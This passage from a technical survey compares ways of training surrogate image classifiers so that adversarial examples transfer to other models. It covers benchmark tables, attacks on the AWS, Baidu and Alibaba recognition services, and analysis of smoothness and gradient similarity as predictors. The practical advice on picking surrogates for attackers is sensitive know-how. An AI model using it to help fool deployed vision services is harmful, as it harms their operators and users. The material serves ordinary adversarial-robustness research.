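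This is also the first-order form of SAM's loss with ρ = λ, but the update differs. Here *g* is the gradient at the current weights, and *g*′ is the gradient after the weights move a distance of 0.1 along *g*. SAM with ρ = 0.1 would use *g*′ alone. Li and colleagues use *g* + 10λ(*g*′ − *g*), which equals 10*g*′ − 9*g* with their ImageNet setting of λ = 1.

A further version estimates the centre and spread of the distribution from the weights that the network passes through during fine-tuning, a method called SWAG. The table gives the rates for each stage in percent. The surrogate is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 4/255, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

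| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, average of 6 targets | ImageNet, DenseNet121 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed network | 43.1 | 35.6 | 15.6 |
| Random weights around it | 57.4 | 63.5 | 31.0 |
| Same, after fine-tuning | 79.0 | 90.0 | 51.0 |
| Same, with SWAG | 83.4 | 98.1 | 73.2 |

Sampling the surrogate's weights at random improved transfer considerably even without fine-tuning, but on CIFAR-10 fine-tuning added more. It also raised the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy among 100 sampled networks from 90.6% to 91.9%.

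An attack that sampled weights around one ResNet-50 also did better than an attack on four different architectures. Its success rate averaged 92.2% across seven ImageNet targets. A joint attack on ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet averaged 46.6%, or 57.5% with a method that reduces differences between their gradients. A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), adds random changes to the input as well as the weights.

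### Tuning the weights during the attack

All of these methods except untuned weight sampling require a set of training images, which an attacker may not have. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, use only the image under attack. Before each of ten attack steps, their program computes the surrogate's loss on the original image *x* and the current adversarial image $x'_t$:

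$$L_{\mathrm{AWT}}=L(f(x'_t),y)+L(f(x),y)$$

The program then lowers this loss with a SAM-style update to the weights. This makes the surrogate slightly better at resisting the current perturbation, so the next attack step has to find a change that also works on the new weights. After the attack, it restores the original weights.

Chen and colleagues combine this with an attack that averages gradients over 20 random points near the image, as in an existing method called PGN. PGN is thus the closest baseline. At 16/255, the success rates in percent were:

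| Surrogate | Attack | Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGN | 75.3 | 82.5 | 80.2 | 49.2 | 66.0 |
| ResNet-50 | With weight tuning | 79.1 | 86.7 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-101 | PGN | 81.0 | 86.1 | 82.1 | 63.0 | 73.4 |
| ResNet-101 | With weight tuning | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 68.0 | 76.8 |

The standard deviations over ten runs are at most 0.5 points, so even the smaller gains are probably real. But the gains are modest next to those from a well-trained surrogate, and the main comparisons include only attacks that leave the weights fixed. The benefit can be larger with a weaker attack. When the attack used only scaled copies of the image, tuning raised its success rate against Inception-v3 from 43.2% to 58.5%.

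Chen and colleagues justify the weight update partly by a correlation of 0.93, across images, between the length of the input gradient and the length of the weight gradient. They infer that reducing one also reduces the other. But both gradients contain the factor $1-s_t$, the probability that the model assigns to wrong classes, so both are usually large for images the model is unsure about and small for images it classifies confidently. The correlation would therefore appear even if flattening the loss with respect to the weights did not flatten it with respect to the pixels.

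*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) adjusts the image, unlike Chen and colleagues' method, which adjusts the weights. It uses a set of surrogates with different weaknesses. For each surrogate, it shifts the adversarial image in the direction that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient there. The final image should therefore still fool the surrogates after small unfavourable changes. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-style images, the method had higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks.

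### Which results are comparable

Two of the methods were evaluated on the same test as LGV, which attacks a set of models saved during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues, and Wu, Luo and Wunsch in their LRS study, used a ResNet-50 surrogate to attack ten ImageNet targets with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their averages for the plain attack and for ILA++, an attack on the network's intermediate layers, agree to a tenth of a point, so they almost certainly used the same set-up.

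| Method | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 27.7 |
| Admix during the attack | 42.4 |
| ILA++ | 62.9 |
| LRS-F | 69.6 |
| LGV | 72.3 |
| Bayesian substitute with SWAG | 91.3 |

LRS-F attacks a single network, while LGV and the Bayesian method spread the attack over many sets of weights, so part of their lead may come from averaging. On CIFAR-10, the gap between LGV (79.2%) and the Bayesian method (83.4%) was much smaller.

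The other methods can't be added to this ranking because their baselines differ too much. From a ResNet-50 to a DenseNet121, the plain iterative attack succeeded 50.6% of the time at 4/255 for Ma and colleagues, but only 35.6% of the time for Li and colleagues at twice the perturbation size, 8/255. The choice of images is probably one reason. Li and colleagues kept only images that every target classified correctly, which favours easy images, while Ma and colleagues required this only of the surrogate and the one target. Results for the momentum attack between the same two architectures differed even more. It succeeded 79.6% of the time at 8/255 for Ma and colleagues, but 39.1% of the time at 16/255 for Chen and colleagues. Ma and colleagues used 40 steps and Chen and colleagues used ten, but the two ResNet-50s may also have been trained differently.

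### Data and compute

The methods' requirements are easier to compare than their success rates:

| Method | Other models needed | Images for tuning | Work before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark surrogate | One teacher | Training set, labels not needed | A full training run |
| Model alignment | One witness | Training set, labels not needed | One pass, tried at three learning rates |
| Meta-surrogate | One to eight source models | Labelled training set | 60 passes on CIFAR-10, about six on ImageNet |
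| Distribution-based fine-tuning | None | Labelled training set | Fine-tuning with an extra loss term |
| Bayesian substitute | None | Labelled training set | Ten passes with two gradients per step |
| Adversarial weight tuning | None | None | None |

Training the meta-surrogate takes more compute than the number of passes over the data suggests. Each update differentiates through seven attack steps on CIFAR-10 or two on ImageNet, and also runs every source model. On ImageNet, with three source models, the last stage of training used three GPUs, although the network being trained had only 19 layers.

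The methods also differ in how much computation the attack needs. The dark surrogate, the aligned model and the meta-surrogate are each a single network, so attacking them takes no more computation than attacking any other network of the same size. The Bayesian method computes a gradient for every set of weights it draws. Weight tuning adds two backward passes per step, a small addition to the 40 gradients that its sampling already needs. But the tuned weights suit only the images under attack, so the attacker has to repeat the tuning for every new batch.

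Alignment takes the least compute of these options for an attacker who has a public classifier and plenty of unlabelled images, and the evidence best supports using a small convolutional network as the witness. An attacker without training images can still sample random weights around those of a trained model or tune the weights during the attack.

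## Differently trained targets and commercial services

Most of the targets so far had standard training on the same data set as the surrogate. A real target may have been trained with CutMix, mixup or label smoothing, and commercial services don't disclose how their models were trained. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of target. Their surrogates ranked in roughly the same order as they did against standard targets, and training the surrogate with the target's augmentation usually made the attack less effective.

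### Copying the target's recipe

The first test used ResNet18 surrogates to attack CIFAR-10 VGG16 targets and varied the training of both. The table compares a standard surrogate with one whose training recipe matches the target's. For each, it gives the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's input gradients, and the untargeted success rate in percent.

| Target's training | Cosine, standard surrogate | Cosine, matched surrogate | Success, standard surrogate | Success, matched surrogate |
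|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 | 69.3 | 54.4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 | 72.3 | 46.7 |

Matching raised the cosine similarity in all four cases but lowered the success rate by 15 to 26 points in three of them. In the fourth case, Cutout, the matched surrogate had a success rate 2.8 points higher, which is within the usual variation between random seeds.

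The caption of the success-rate table gives no perturbation budget, but it may have been 8/255, since the standard surrogate's rates are close to the 71.4% it reached against a standard VGG16 at that budget. If so, matching the surrogate's training to the target's helped somewhat. A mixup surrogate fooled a standard VGG16 at most 49.1% of the time and did better against a mixup target, even though the standard surrogate did slightly worse against the mixup target than against the standard one. The mixup surrogate still fooled the mixup target less often than the standard surrogate did.

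Against adversarially trained targets, however, matching the surrogate's training to the target's raised the attack success rate from 51.3% to 77.0% in one case and from 22.5% to 69.6% in another. These targets have learned to resist many of the small changes that fool an ordinary network, so an attacker does better with a surrogate that resists them too.

Even so, the best surrogate against every kind of target combined SAM with one of the two input penalties. An attacker who knows that the target was trained with mixup should therefore still train the surrogate with SAM and one of these penalties rather than with mixup.

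Zhang and colleagues extend their shifted-data hypothesis to predict that, averaged over differently trained targets, a surrogate trained on ordinary data should have gradients more similar to the target's than one trained on altered data. They score each surrogate by adding a point for every target with which its gradient cosine similarity is higher than the standard surrogate's and subtracting a point for every target with which it is lower. Over six kinds of target, CutMix, mixup and label smoothing each score −4, while SAM and Jacobian regularization each score +6.

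This score gives a difference of 0.001 the same weight as one of 0.122. Averaging the differences leads to the same conclusion but a different ranking, in which mixup lowers the cosine by 0.035, and CutMix and label smoothing lower it by about 0.05. Both calculations assume that the six kinds of target are equally likely. If the target were trained either normally or with mixup, a mixup surrogate would have a higher expected cosine than a standard one once the probability of mixup exceeded about 46%, but judging by the success rates, it would still be the worse choice.

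### Why a more similar gradient can transfer worse

The mixup result is the hardest to explain. Against a mixup target, the finished attack succeeds less often from a mixup surrogate than from a standard one. Judging by the cosines, though, the mixup surrogate's first step should raise the target's loss about four times as much as a standard surrogate's step of equal length.

One possible reason is that the advantage disappears during the attack. The cosine was measured only at the original image, and the CIFAR-10 mixup surrogates were mostly less smooth than standard ones, so their gradients may become less aligned with the target's as the attack changes the image. Comparing the surrogate's and target's gradients at each step of the attack would test this. If the explanation is right, the transfer rate of a mixup surrogate should also be closer to that of a standard one when the attack takes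 a single step.

Alternatively, the shared direction might raise the target's loss without changing its label. Mixup trains a network to become less certain as an image blends into another. The same changes might therefore reduce confidence in two mixup networks, even if they favour no particular wrong class. The loss can rise from 0.1 to 0.6 while the correct class still has more than half the probability. Recording the target's loss as well as its label could test this conjecture.

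The mean cosine may also mislead, because a few images with very similar gradients can raise it a great deal but add only a few successes. Zhang and colleagues report only means, so this could be true of their results.

### Label-smoothed targets

The standard surrogate's gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.014 with the label-smoothed target's gradient, a tenth of its similarity with a standard target's, but the attack still succeeded 72.3% of the time. The label-smoothed target's gradient may be a poor guide to its weaknesses, in which case low similarity would not reliably predict whether an attack will fail.

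Fu and colleagues provide evidence for this from a heavily smoothed network that resisted most direct PGD attacks but few PGD examples from a standard network. They repeated the transfer test with two other attacks and a second adversarially trained target, which used a method called TRADES. The table gives the accuracy that remained, in percent:

| Attack on a standard network | Smoothed target | Adversarially trained target | TRADES target |
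|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 50.3 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| PGD | 8.2 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 9.2 | 85.2 | 87.9 |

The smoothed target's 91.8% error rate under PGD is higher than the 72.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured, but the 91.8% includes the roughly 5% of images that the target misclassifies without an attack. All the networks also shared one architecture, which makes transfer easier.

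The TRADES target's accuracy on the adversarial images was higher than the 84.9% reported for it on clean images, so the two tests probably used different images or different versions of the network. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but this discrepancy is far too small to explain the contrast between the smoothed target and the other two.

Not every unusual recipe leaves a target so exposed, as the targets with very low learning rates showed.

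### Three cloud services

For the second test, Zhang and colleagues sent adversarial examples from their ImageNette surrogates to the image-recognition services of Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. The untargeted success rates, in percent, were:

| Surrogate training | AWS, 8/255 | AWS, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 53.8 | 18.6 | 52.2 |
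| Mixup | 8.6 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 39.6 | 12.4 | 33.8 |
| CutMix | 8.0 | 10.8 | 19.4 | 35.0 | 12.4 | 29.2 |
| Cutout | 9.6 | 13.0 | 27.2 | 48.4 | 18.6 | 51.8 |
| Label smoothing | 9.6 | 12.0 | 23.4 | 43.0 | 12.2 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial, small perturbations | 9.6 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 60.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial, large perturbations | 7.8 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 53.4 | 15.6 | 60.0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 10.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
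| Jacobian regularization | 9.8 | 22.6 | 46.4 | 60.6 | 48.2 | 79.6 |
| SAM | 10.2 | 16.4 | 37.2 | 59.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
| SAM and input-gradient penalty | 11.0 | 28.4 | 54.2 | 63.8 | 55.8 | 93.4 |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 11.4 | 16.2 | 45.8 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 |

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, adversarial examples from surrogates trained with either input penalty transferred better to all three services than those from the standard surrogate. Examples from surrogates trained with mixup, CutMix or label smoothing transferred worse than the standard surrogate's. On Baidu and Alibaba, examples from the surrogate trained with SAM and the input-gradient penalty transferred slightly better at 8/255 than the standard surrogate's did at 16/255.

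The table has no error bars. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images per test and a sampling error of about two points for a rate near 50%. The 23-point gap between standard training and CutMix on Alibaba is far larger, but the 2.6-point gap between them on AWS could be due to chance. Variation between surrogates may be a bigger problem, since the input-gradient penalty gave very uneven results across seeds on ImageNette.

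The surrogate adversarially trained with large perturbations did worse than the standard one on all three services at 8/255. At 16/255 on Alibaba, however, it reached 60.0%, compared with 52.2% for standard training and 82.6% for adversarial training with small perturbations.

#### What counts as a success

Zhang and colleagues used the code from *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of attacks on commercial cloud services. These services return several labels, each with a confidence score, and the labels do not match the surrogate's classes. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%.

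Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which of a service's labels were acceptable for each class, sometimes including broad ones such as "sport" for a baseball. An untargeted attack succeeds only if no acceptable label for the true class remains above a threshold, which they set at 50% for AWS and Google and 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. A targeted attack succeeds if an acceptable label for the chosen class appears above the threshold, even if the correct label is still there.

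This explains how the standard surrogate's targeted rate on AWS at 8/255 could be 23.0%, more than twice its untargeted rate, a result that would otherwise be impossible. Doubling the budget raised the targeted rate only to 23.8%, so many of the counted successes probably come from labels that AWS would also return for the unaltered image. The low untargeted rates on AWS may also partly reflect its broad labels. Mao and colleagues warn against using their measure to rank services by robustness.

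The targeted attack success rates on Alibaba's service seem more informative. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the rate was 6.4% when the surrogate had standard training, 18.0% with SAM and the input-gradient penalty, and 3.0% with CutMix.

### The disagreement with Mao and colleagues

Mao and colleagues had concluded that neither data augmentation nor adversarial training of the surrogate had a strong link with success on cloud services. Because surrogate-level choices interacted in complicated ways, they advised attackers to find a good surrogate by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues state that their own results contradict this. The two studies differ in several ways:

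| | Mao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services | AWS, Baidu, Alibaba, Google | AWS, Baidu, Alibaba |
| Surrogates | ResNet-18, -34 and -50, with and without pretraining | Pretrained ResNet50 |
| Augmentation | Colour changes, flips, rotation, shifts, perspective | Mixup, CutMix, Cutout, label smoothing |
| Attacks | Nine, averaged in a regression | PGD |
| Budget | About 25/255 | 8/255 and 16/255 |

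Mao and colleagues tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on the same 200 images. They used a linear regression to estimate how many percentage points each choice adds to the success rate when the others are held fixed. For object recognition, augmentation added an estimated 0.4 points to the untargeted rate. When the regression also included the attacks, the standard error was 0.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 1.0 points.

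That interval is narrow enough for the earlier study to have detected an effect as large as CutMix's. In the later study, CutMix reduced the standard surrogate's success rate by 37% in relative terms, averaged over the three services at 16/255. The earlier study's average success rate was only 14%, partly because several of its nine attacks barely transfer, but the same relative reduction would still lower it by about five percentage points.

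The kind of augmentation better explains the disagreement between the two studies. Rotating or recolouring an image leaves its label unchanged, while mixup, CutMix and label smoothing change labels. Cutout also keeps the label, and it lowered the average rate on the three services by only 2.1 points at 16/255. The same proportional loss from an average of 14% would be 0.7 points, or about two standard errors. The studies conflict much less than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because the earlier one found no harm from label-preserving changes and the later one found serious harm only when the labels changed.

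In the earlier study's object recognition task, augmentation could also hardly alter the input gradients of the pretrained surrogates, because Mao and colleagues trained only the last layer and left all the others fixed. Their regression is consistent with this explanation, since augmentation added 1.4 points for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and pretraining exactly cancelled this gain. In a second task, recognizing gender from photographs of faces, they fine-tuned whole networks, and augmentation added about one point.

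For adversarial training, the strength of the perturbations used in training could explain the disagreement. Mao and colleagues used one version of the method, which added one point in object recognition and subtracted about two in gender recognition. The effect depends so much on perturbation strength that it could easily be close to zero at any single setting.

#### Damage that needs no surrogate

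At the larger budget, some attacks may succeed without relying on the surrogate's gradient. Mao and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled a surrogate. These images fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. Gradient-based attacks averaged only 23.2%, 19.3%, 6.4% and 7.1% on the same services. If random noise fools the services this often, the surrogate's training has less influence on the result.

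They also found that success rose with the Euclidean length of the perturbation, with correlations above 0.8, even though most of the attacks had the same per-pixel limit. On a smooth surrogate, the signs of PGD's updates should flip less often from step to step, so more pixel values reach the limit and the perturbation becomes longer. Part of the advantage of the input penalties on cloud services in the later study could therefore come from stronger distortion instead of a better direction.

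Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of the perturbations' Euclidean length to future work. Sending the services images with added random noise of the same length as each surrogate's perturbations would help to measure it. So would sending the unaltered images, which would also show how many of the failures on AWS occur without the attack.

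## How well smoothness and gradient similarity predict transfer

The theoretical bounds are too loose to show whether smoothness and gradient similarity govern transfer, so the evidence comes from measurements. Zhang and colleagues ran regressions across their surrogates and found that the two properties together accounted for most of the variation in success rates. However, the two properties explain some individual comparisons poorly, and other researchers have proposed different predictors.

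### The regressions

For each target and perturbation budget, Zhang and colleagues correlated the transfer success rate with four properties of the surrogate: its accuracy, how often the attack fools it, its smoothness, and its gradient similarity to the target. They then fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate}\approx a+b\cdot\text{smoothness}+c\cdot\text{similarity}$$

by least squares. The fit's *R*² is the share of the variance in success rates that the formula reproduces. The table gives the correlations and *R*² at the smallest and largest budgets, with smoother surrogates counted as higher:

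| Data set | Target | Similarity, 4/255 | Similarity, 16/255 | Smoothness, 4/255 | Smoothness, 16/255 | *R*², 4/255 | *R*², 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 91% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 92% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 87% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 88% | 77% |
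| ImageNette | VGG16 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 85% | 78% |
| ImageNette | DenseNet121 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 82% | 83% |
| ImageNette | MobileNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 72% | 80% |
| ImageNette | Xception | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 69% | 75% |

Smoothness and gradient similarity together explain 77% to 92% of the variance in transfer on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette, across all three perturbation budgets. Adding accuracy and the rate at which the attack fools the surrogate as predictors raises *R*² by at most 5 points. The correlation between accuracy alone and transfer ranges from −0.26 to 0.29. It is slightly positive at 4/255 and negative at 16/255 for all eight targets.

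On CIFAR-10, similarity matters most at small budgets and smoothness matters more as the budget grows, as the theory suggests. Against ResNet50, similarity alone explains 83% of the variance in transferability at 4/255 and smoothness adds 8 percentage points, while at 16/255 similarity explains 58% and smoothness adds 30. The pattern is weaker on ImageNette, where the correlation between transferability and similarity hardly falls with larger budgets for three of the four targets and stays higher than the correlation with smoothness at every budget.

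The published figures also determine how the two properties relate to each other. If $r_S$ and $r_\sigma$ are the correlations of similarity and smoothness with success, and *q* is their correlation with each other, then

$$R^2=\frac{r_S^2+r_\sigma^2-2\,r_S\,r_\sigma\,q}{1-q^2}$$

For ResNet50, the figures at 4/255 allow *q* to be either 0.30 or 0.78. Smoothness and similarity both describe the models on clean images, so *q* can't depend on the budget, and only 0.30 also fits the figures at the other two budgets. The same calculation gives values between about 0.1 and 0.4 across the eight targets, so smoother surrogates tended to be slightly more similar to the target. Smoothness and similarity trade off within some methods, such as adversarial training, but not across these surrogates in general.

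Knowing *q* lets us separate the contributions of similarity and smoothness. Against ResNet50 at 4/255, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity is associated with an increase of 0.82 standard deviations in success when smoothness is fixed. For smoothness, with similarity fixed, the increase is 0.29. At 16/255, the two are almost equal, at 0.59 for similarity and 0.58 for smoothness.

### What a good fit leaves open

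Accuracy correlates weakly with transfer partly because Zhang and colleagues limited the penalties to keep surrogate accuracy above 90%, so accuracy varied too little to explain much of the variation in transfer. The regressions therefore don't show that an attacker could use a surrogate with 60% accuracy.

The *R*² values measure how well the formula fits the same surrogates used to set its coefficients. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many surrogates the regressions include, but many of the surrogates differ only in random seed or in the strength of one method, so they aren't independent. A formula could fit well mainly by separating a cluster of augmented surrogates, with low similarity and poor transfer, from a cluster of regularized ones. A stricter test would leave out every surrogate trained with one method, fit the formula to the rest and predict the success rates of those left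 out.

Each combination of target and budget also has its own regression, so the formula doesn't explain why one target is easier to fool than another. Attacks from a standard surrogate succeeded about equally often against a standard VGG16 and a label-smoothed one, even though the surrogate's gradient similarity to the two targets differed tenfold.

An attacker also cannot apply the formula directly, because measuring similarity requires the target's gradients. Smoothness can be measured from the surrogate alone, but by itself it explains between 17% and 60% of the variance, depending on the target and budget.

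The declining role of similarity on CIFAR-10 could also be partly an artefact of success rates near 100%. Six surrogates were trained with SAM, one of the three gradient penalties, or SAM and an input penalty together. Across these six, the correlation between the published cosine with VGG16 and the untargeted success rate is 0.93 at 4/255 but only 0.10 at 16/255. At the larger budget, all six rates lie between 98.3% and 99.9%, so there is almost no variation to explain. Targeted success rates are further below 100%, and their correlation with the cosine still falls, from 0.82 at 4/255 to 0.43 at 16/255. Estimates from six surrogates are rough, but the decline seems to be partly real.

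The regressions also can't establish cause, because each training method changes several properties at once. The input-gradient penalty comes closest to changing smoothness alone. It made the surrogate much smoother but barely changed the average cosine similarity between its gradients and VGG16's, and the success rate against VGG16 at 8/255 rose from 71.4% to 93.2%. This is good evidence that smoothness matters, although the penalty also changes the surrogate's confidence and its resistance to attack.

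### Hard cases for the two-factor account

On CIFAR-10, SAM beat the smoother surrogate trained with an input-gradient penalty in 23 of 24 comparisons, but on ImageNette it lost 21 of 24. Smoothness alone therefore can't rank surrogates. Gradient similarity can explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the cosine similarity with VGG16's gradients was 0.196 for SAM and 0.139 for the penalized surrogate. Zhang and colleagues don't report these similarities for SAM or the penalized surrogates on ImageNette, so their results don't show whether similarity accounts for the reversal.

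The comparison between SAM and Jacobian regularization is harder to explain. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian-regularized surrogate beat SAM against three of the four targets at a budget of 4/255, two at 8/255 and none at 16/255. Jacobian regularization generally gives smoother models, and SAM had slightly higher cosine similarity with VGG16. Under the two-factor account, SAM should therefore have done relatively better at the smallest budget, but it did so at the largest. This may be because the Jacobian-regularized surrogate had the second-weakest of five penalties, and weaker penalties generally gave less smoothness.

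CutMix with a teacher's labels changes the surrogate's training data but improves transfer, contrary to a simple reading of the shifted-data hypothesis. Yang, Xiao and Yu did not measure this surrogate's gradient similarity to the target, and Zhang and colleagues did not train such a surrogate. If its gradients were more similar to the target's than a standard surrogate's are, the two-factor account would still hold, and the shifted-data hypothesis would need to be narrowed, perhaps to data whose labels describe the image badly. If they were less similar, greater smoothness or some third property would have to explain the improvement.

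### The dispute over generalization

A surrogate generalizes well if it is nearly as accurate on new images as on its training images. Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a smaller gap between the two can improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues' surrogates show no such general relation:

| CIFAR-10 surrogate | Gap between training and test accuracy, points | Success against ResNet50 at 8/255, % |
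|---|---|---|
| Strong mixup | 3.87 | 31.3 |
| Strong CutMix | 4.06 | 19.5 |
| SAM | 4.80 | 97.5 |
| Weak mixup | 4.96 | 57.1 |
| Jacobian regularization | 5.54 | 94.1 |
| Standard | 5.60 | 79.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 7.24 | 96.0 |

Neither a small nor a large gap between training and test accuracy reliably predicts good transfer. Strong mixup and strong CutMix have the smallest gaps and transfer worst, while the input-gradient penalty has the largest gap and transfers very well. But SAM has a small gap and excellent transfer. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 surrogates classified every training image correctly, so their gap equals their test error. The weak correlations with accuracy in the regressions therefore apply to the gap as well.

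The ImageNette figures are more extreme but less useful. The strong CutMix surrogate reached 97.7% on test images and 82.5% on training images, a gap of −15 points. The training accuracy was probably measured on images that CutMix had altered, in which case the gap doesn't measure generalization.

#### What the theorem covers

Wang and Farnia's theorem concerns a different gap. They score an attack δ by the loss that remains for the best classifier in a whole family of possible targets:

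$$L_{\mathrm{transfer}}(\delta)=\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_v(x+\delta(x,y)),y\big)\big]$$

The theorem limits how much this score can differ between the training images and new ones. The limit gets smaller with more training images and larger as the spectral norms of the surrogate's layers increase. The theorem does not give a minimum for the score itself, so the difference can be small even when an attack transfers badly to both sets of images.

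The theorem also requires the surrogate to have a smooth loss and activation functions with bounded second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Its score assumes that the target is the classifier that best withstands the attack, but a real target is usually fixed beforehand.

Wang and Farnia also report that stopping training early, like limiting the spectral norms, improved transfer in practice.

#### Early stopping

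In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) studied early stopping by generating adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 surrogate after every training epoch. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 50 and 100. For each of nine target models, the examples that transferred best came from surrogates saved between epochs 51 and 55. When they moved the cut in the learning rate, the peak moved with it, except when the cut came before training had settled. Without a cut, transfer levelled off without peaking.

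One earlier explanation was that networks first learn robust features, which small perturbations can't easily change, and later learn fragile ones. If so, a surrogate trained on data with mostly fragile features should keep improving as it learns them. Instead, it peaked at about the same time as one trained on data with mostly robust features.

The timing fits the sharpness of the training loss better. The largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian with respect to the weights dropped just after each cut in the learning rate, then slowly rose as transfer declined. Gubri and colleagues therefore trained surrogates with SAM over unusually large neighbourhoods of the weights. This improved transfer by up to 47 points over early stopping. Accuracy on clean images stayed similar to that of ordinary training, so transfer can evidently improve a great deal with almost no change in generalization.

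Zhang and colleagues found only a weak link between sharpness with respect to the weights and smoothness with respect to the pixels. Measuring smoothness and gradient similarity after each training pass would test the two-factor account on surrogates that share one architecture and one training run.

### Rival and refined accounts

The idea that a jagged loss harms transfer goes back at least to *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018). That paper also points out that adversarial examples can transfer from model A to model B without transferring from B to A, which gradient similarity alone can't explain. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several competing explanations for transfer, including similar decision boundaries, shared fragile features and flatness around the adversarial example, and notes conflicting results on flatness.

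#### Flatness at the adversarial example

Fan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenge the belief that adversarial examples in flatter regions always transfer better. They bound the difference between the surrogate's and the target's loss on an adversarial example by three terms. The first depends on how the two models' losses and gradients differ on the clean image, the second on the surrogate's gradient at the adversarial example, and the third on the surrogate's second derivatives there. An attack that reduces only the gradient can end where the second derivatives are large, so flatness measured by the gradient alone doesn't guarantee a low bound.

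Fan and colleagues treat the first term as fixed once the attacker has chosen the models, and expect it to be small if the models' predictions agree on clean images. This makes sense for designing an attack but not for choosing a surrogate, because two standard CIFAR-10 networks can agree on most images while their gradients are 82 degrees apart. The difference between such gradients is small only where both are short.

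Chen and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why flatness might help. They propose that a small input change can reproduce the effect of any small change to a model's weights. If the loss stays high everywhere around an adversarial example, the example should therefore also fool models with slightly different weights. But independently trained networks usually have very different weights, and the argument starts from models with the same architecture, so it explains transfer to models similar to the surrogate better than transfer to unrelated ones.

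#### Other kinds of similarity

Comparing two models' gradients on clean images may be too narrow a measure of their similarity. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, the surrogates only need to match the targets in one respect, which is which altered images have a high loss on average. A mixup surrogate and a mixup target might not match in this respect, even though their gradients have a relatively high cosine similarity on clean images.

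*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares internal activations instead, using a score called centered kernel alignment. A decision tree predicted transfer success with over 90% accuracy for all the black-box attacks tested and for Carlini and Wagner's attack. But results varied across subsets of the data, so the relation may not hold for new models. An attacker can't compute this score without access to the target's activations.

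*Defense That Attacks* attributes the success of adversarially trained surrogates to the features they use. Using integrated gradients, which assign each pixel a share of the prediction, it found that adversarially trained models relied on more general features. Attacks on those features also worked on other models. EfficientNet-B0 tended to use broad features even with standard training, and it was often an effective surrogate. Shared features may be another description of gradient similarity, because models that rely on the same parts of an image should respond to similar changes. Adding a measure of shared features to the regressions would show whether it explains anything more.

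#### Predictors that need only the surrogate

A predictor that doesn't involve the target would be the most useful to an attacker. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) tests one candidate, a model's preference for simple functions. The surrogates were CLIP models, pretrained on images and text and then fine-tuned, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 backbones. A parameter β controlled the preference, and each surrogate was used to generate 5,000 adversarial examples from CIFAR-10. Against both targets, examples from the surrogates with the strongest preference (β = 0.7) transferred best. Transfer did not rise steadily with the preference, though, and the study attributes an exception at β = 0.9 to the surrogate's greater robustness. Simple functions tend to vary slowly, so this predictor may overlap heavily with smoothness.

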